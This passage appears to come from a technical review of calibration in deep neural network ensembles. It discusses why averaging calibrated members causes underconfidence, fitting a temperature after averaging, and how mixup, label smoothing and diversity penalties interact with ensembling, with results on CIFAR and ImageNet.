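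Wu and Gales (2021) argue in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that an ensemble of calibrated members must be underconfident if it is more accurate than its members are on average. Calibrated members have an average confidence equal to their average accuracy, and the ensemble's average confidence cannot exceed that value.

For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery also calculate how the gap depends on disagreement. Let p be the predicted probability of the first class, and let Y be 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise. They define a score that is zero for a calibrated network and tends to be negative for an underconfident one:

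average of [(Y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

Averaging several networks lowers this score by an amount that grows with the squared differences between their predictions, so the diversity that makes ensembles useful also makes them less confident. This does no harm when the members are overconfident, as ordinary networks often are.

### Fit the temperature after averaging

Rahaman and Thiery tested the order of the two steps on CIFAR-100:

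| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8 | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4 | 5.9 | 0.78 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the temperature-scaled networks | 78.4 | 13.2 | 0.86 |
| Ensemble, temperature-scaled after averaging | 78.4 | 3.4 | 0.77 |

Calibrating the members before averaging raised the ensemble's ECE from 5.9% to 13.2%. Fitting one temperature to the averaged prediction instead reduced it to 3.4%. This method raises each averaged probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the three-network example, T = 1/3 would change the confidences of 0.80 and 0.60 to 0.985 and 0.77, close to the true accuracies of 98.5% and 80%.

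The best temperature was below 1 in all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, so calibration made the ensemble's predictions less uncertain. People use ensembles to increase entropy, but more entropy is not always better.

They also report that temperature scaling helped the ensemble with OOD detection, as the gap between its median entropy on CIFAR-10 images and on a set of unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images grew from 0.36 to 0.52 nats. This is weak evidence, because changing the temperature can widen the gap without improving the ranking of images by entropy. In Lafage and colleagues' ImageNet test, temperature scaling slightly lowered the ensemble's AUROC for OOD images.

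Later work mostly supports fitting the temperature to the ensemble. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found the same underconfidence in ensembles that forecast El Niño and corrected it by scaling the averaged probabilities. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* found that a single shared temperature works about equally well before or after averaging, as long as it is chosen to minimise the ensemble's loss rather than the members' individual losses. But the improvements were often modest, and on a small graph dataset this scaling could make calibration worse.

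In the same work, larger ensembles did best with weaker weight decay than a single network did on three of four tasks. For four networks on CIFAR-10, tuning the decay for the whole ensemble reduced the ECE from 0.9% to 0.6% without a clear change in accuracy. For eight networks on a table of forest data, it lowered the error rate from 3.31% to 3.16% but raised the ECE from 0.1% to 0.4%. Such tuning takes a lot of compute, because each candidate setting requires training a new ensemble.

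Using the ensemble's loss to decide when to stop training adds almost no overhead if the members train side by side, and it gave more consistent gains. The members trained for longer and generally became worse calibrated individually, but the ensemble's error rate and NLL improved. Temperature scaling afterwards brought no significant further benefit.

### Label smoothing and mixup inside an ensemble

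Penalties that discourage confidence make each ensemble member less overconfident, so there is less overconfidence for averaging to correct. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) tested mixup, which blends pairs of training images, in deep ensembles, BatchEnsemble and MC-dropout. They used Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In every case, mixup made the averaged predictions more accurate but worse calibrated. Label smoothing also worsened calibration on CIFAR-10, particularly at strengths of 0.2 and above.

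The effect was much smaller on ImageNet, where mixup raised BatchEnsemble's ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1%. It can be large when training data are scarce. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no mixup | 63.7 | 20.7 | 1.51 |
| One network, mixup | 66.5 | 7.0 | 1.03 |
| 30 networks, mixup | 70.7 | 13.9 | 0.96 |
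| 30 networks, mixup, temperature-scaled after averaging | 69.9 | 3.3 | 0.91 |

Mixup and averaging each lowered the NLL, but averaging the mixup networks doubled their ECE. Fitting a temperature afterwards removed most of this calibration error and gave the best NLL of the four. This required holding out 50 of the 1,000 images, which explains the small loss of accuracy. With so few held-out images, the ECE also varied considerably between held-out sets (standard deviation 1.9 points).

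The extra doubt was still excessive when Rahaman and Thiery added noise to the test images, even though networks tend to be overconfident on difficult images. The ECE was 6.6% for single mixup networks, 15.1% for their ensemble and 1.7% for the ensemble after temperature scaling.

Wen and colleagues correct the problem during training instead. After each pass through the training data, they compare accuracy with confidence for every class on held-out images, then apply mixup only to the classes on which the network is overconfident. They used mixup after more than 80% of passes for cats and dogs but fewer than 10% for cars and ships. With this method, BatchEnsemble's ECE on the CIFAR datasets was less than a fifth of its value with ordinary mixup, and accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points.

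A penalty can also act on the ensemble's diversity rather than its members' confidence. Petrulionyte (2021), in *Improving Deep Ensembles for Better Deep Uncertainty Quantification*, tested two penalties that discourage members from making the same predictions. Both could improve calibration, but the results depended heavily on the penalty's strength. A strength chosen using held-out data from the training distribution did not reliably work on shifted images, where the extra diversity matters most.

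None of these experiments used an ensemble of networks trained with L1, PER or another logit penalty. Averaging such networks would probably make their predictions underconfident on familiar images too, because PER alone had already removed most of the ResNet-50's calibration error on CIFAR-100. A temperature fitted after averaging should correct much of this underconfidence, but would also remove some of the high entropy that the penalty was meant to produce.
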